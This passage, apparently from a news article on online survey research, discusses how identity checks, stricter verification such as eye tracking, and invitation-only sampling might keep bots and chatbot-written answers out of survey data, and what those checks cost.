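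Identity checks make those accounts harder to get. The platforms with low failure rates in Zhang and colleagues' study have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. But a check at enrolment doesn't show who answers a particular survey. Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked", so the 45% who copied or pasted had presumably passed its check. Stricter checks, such as eye tracking or video, would be harder to get past. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that such checks would also drive away people with reasons to avoid being registered, such as undocumented workers and political minorities, whom online surveys had made easier to reach.

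For research that needs very reliable data, Westwood suggests inviting people from a list of addresses instead of letting them sign up. This stops people from signing up bots, though an invited person could still ask a chatbot for the answers.
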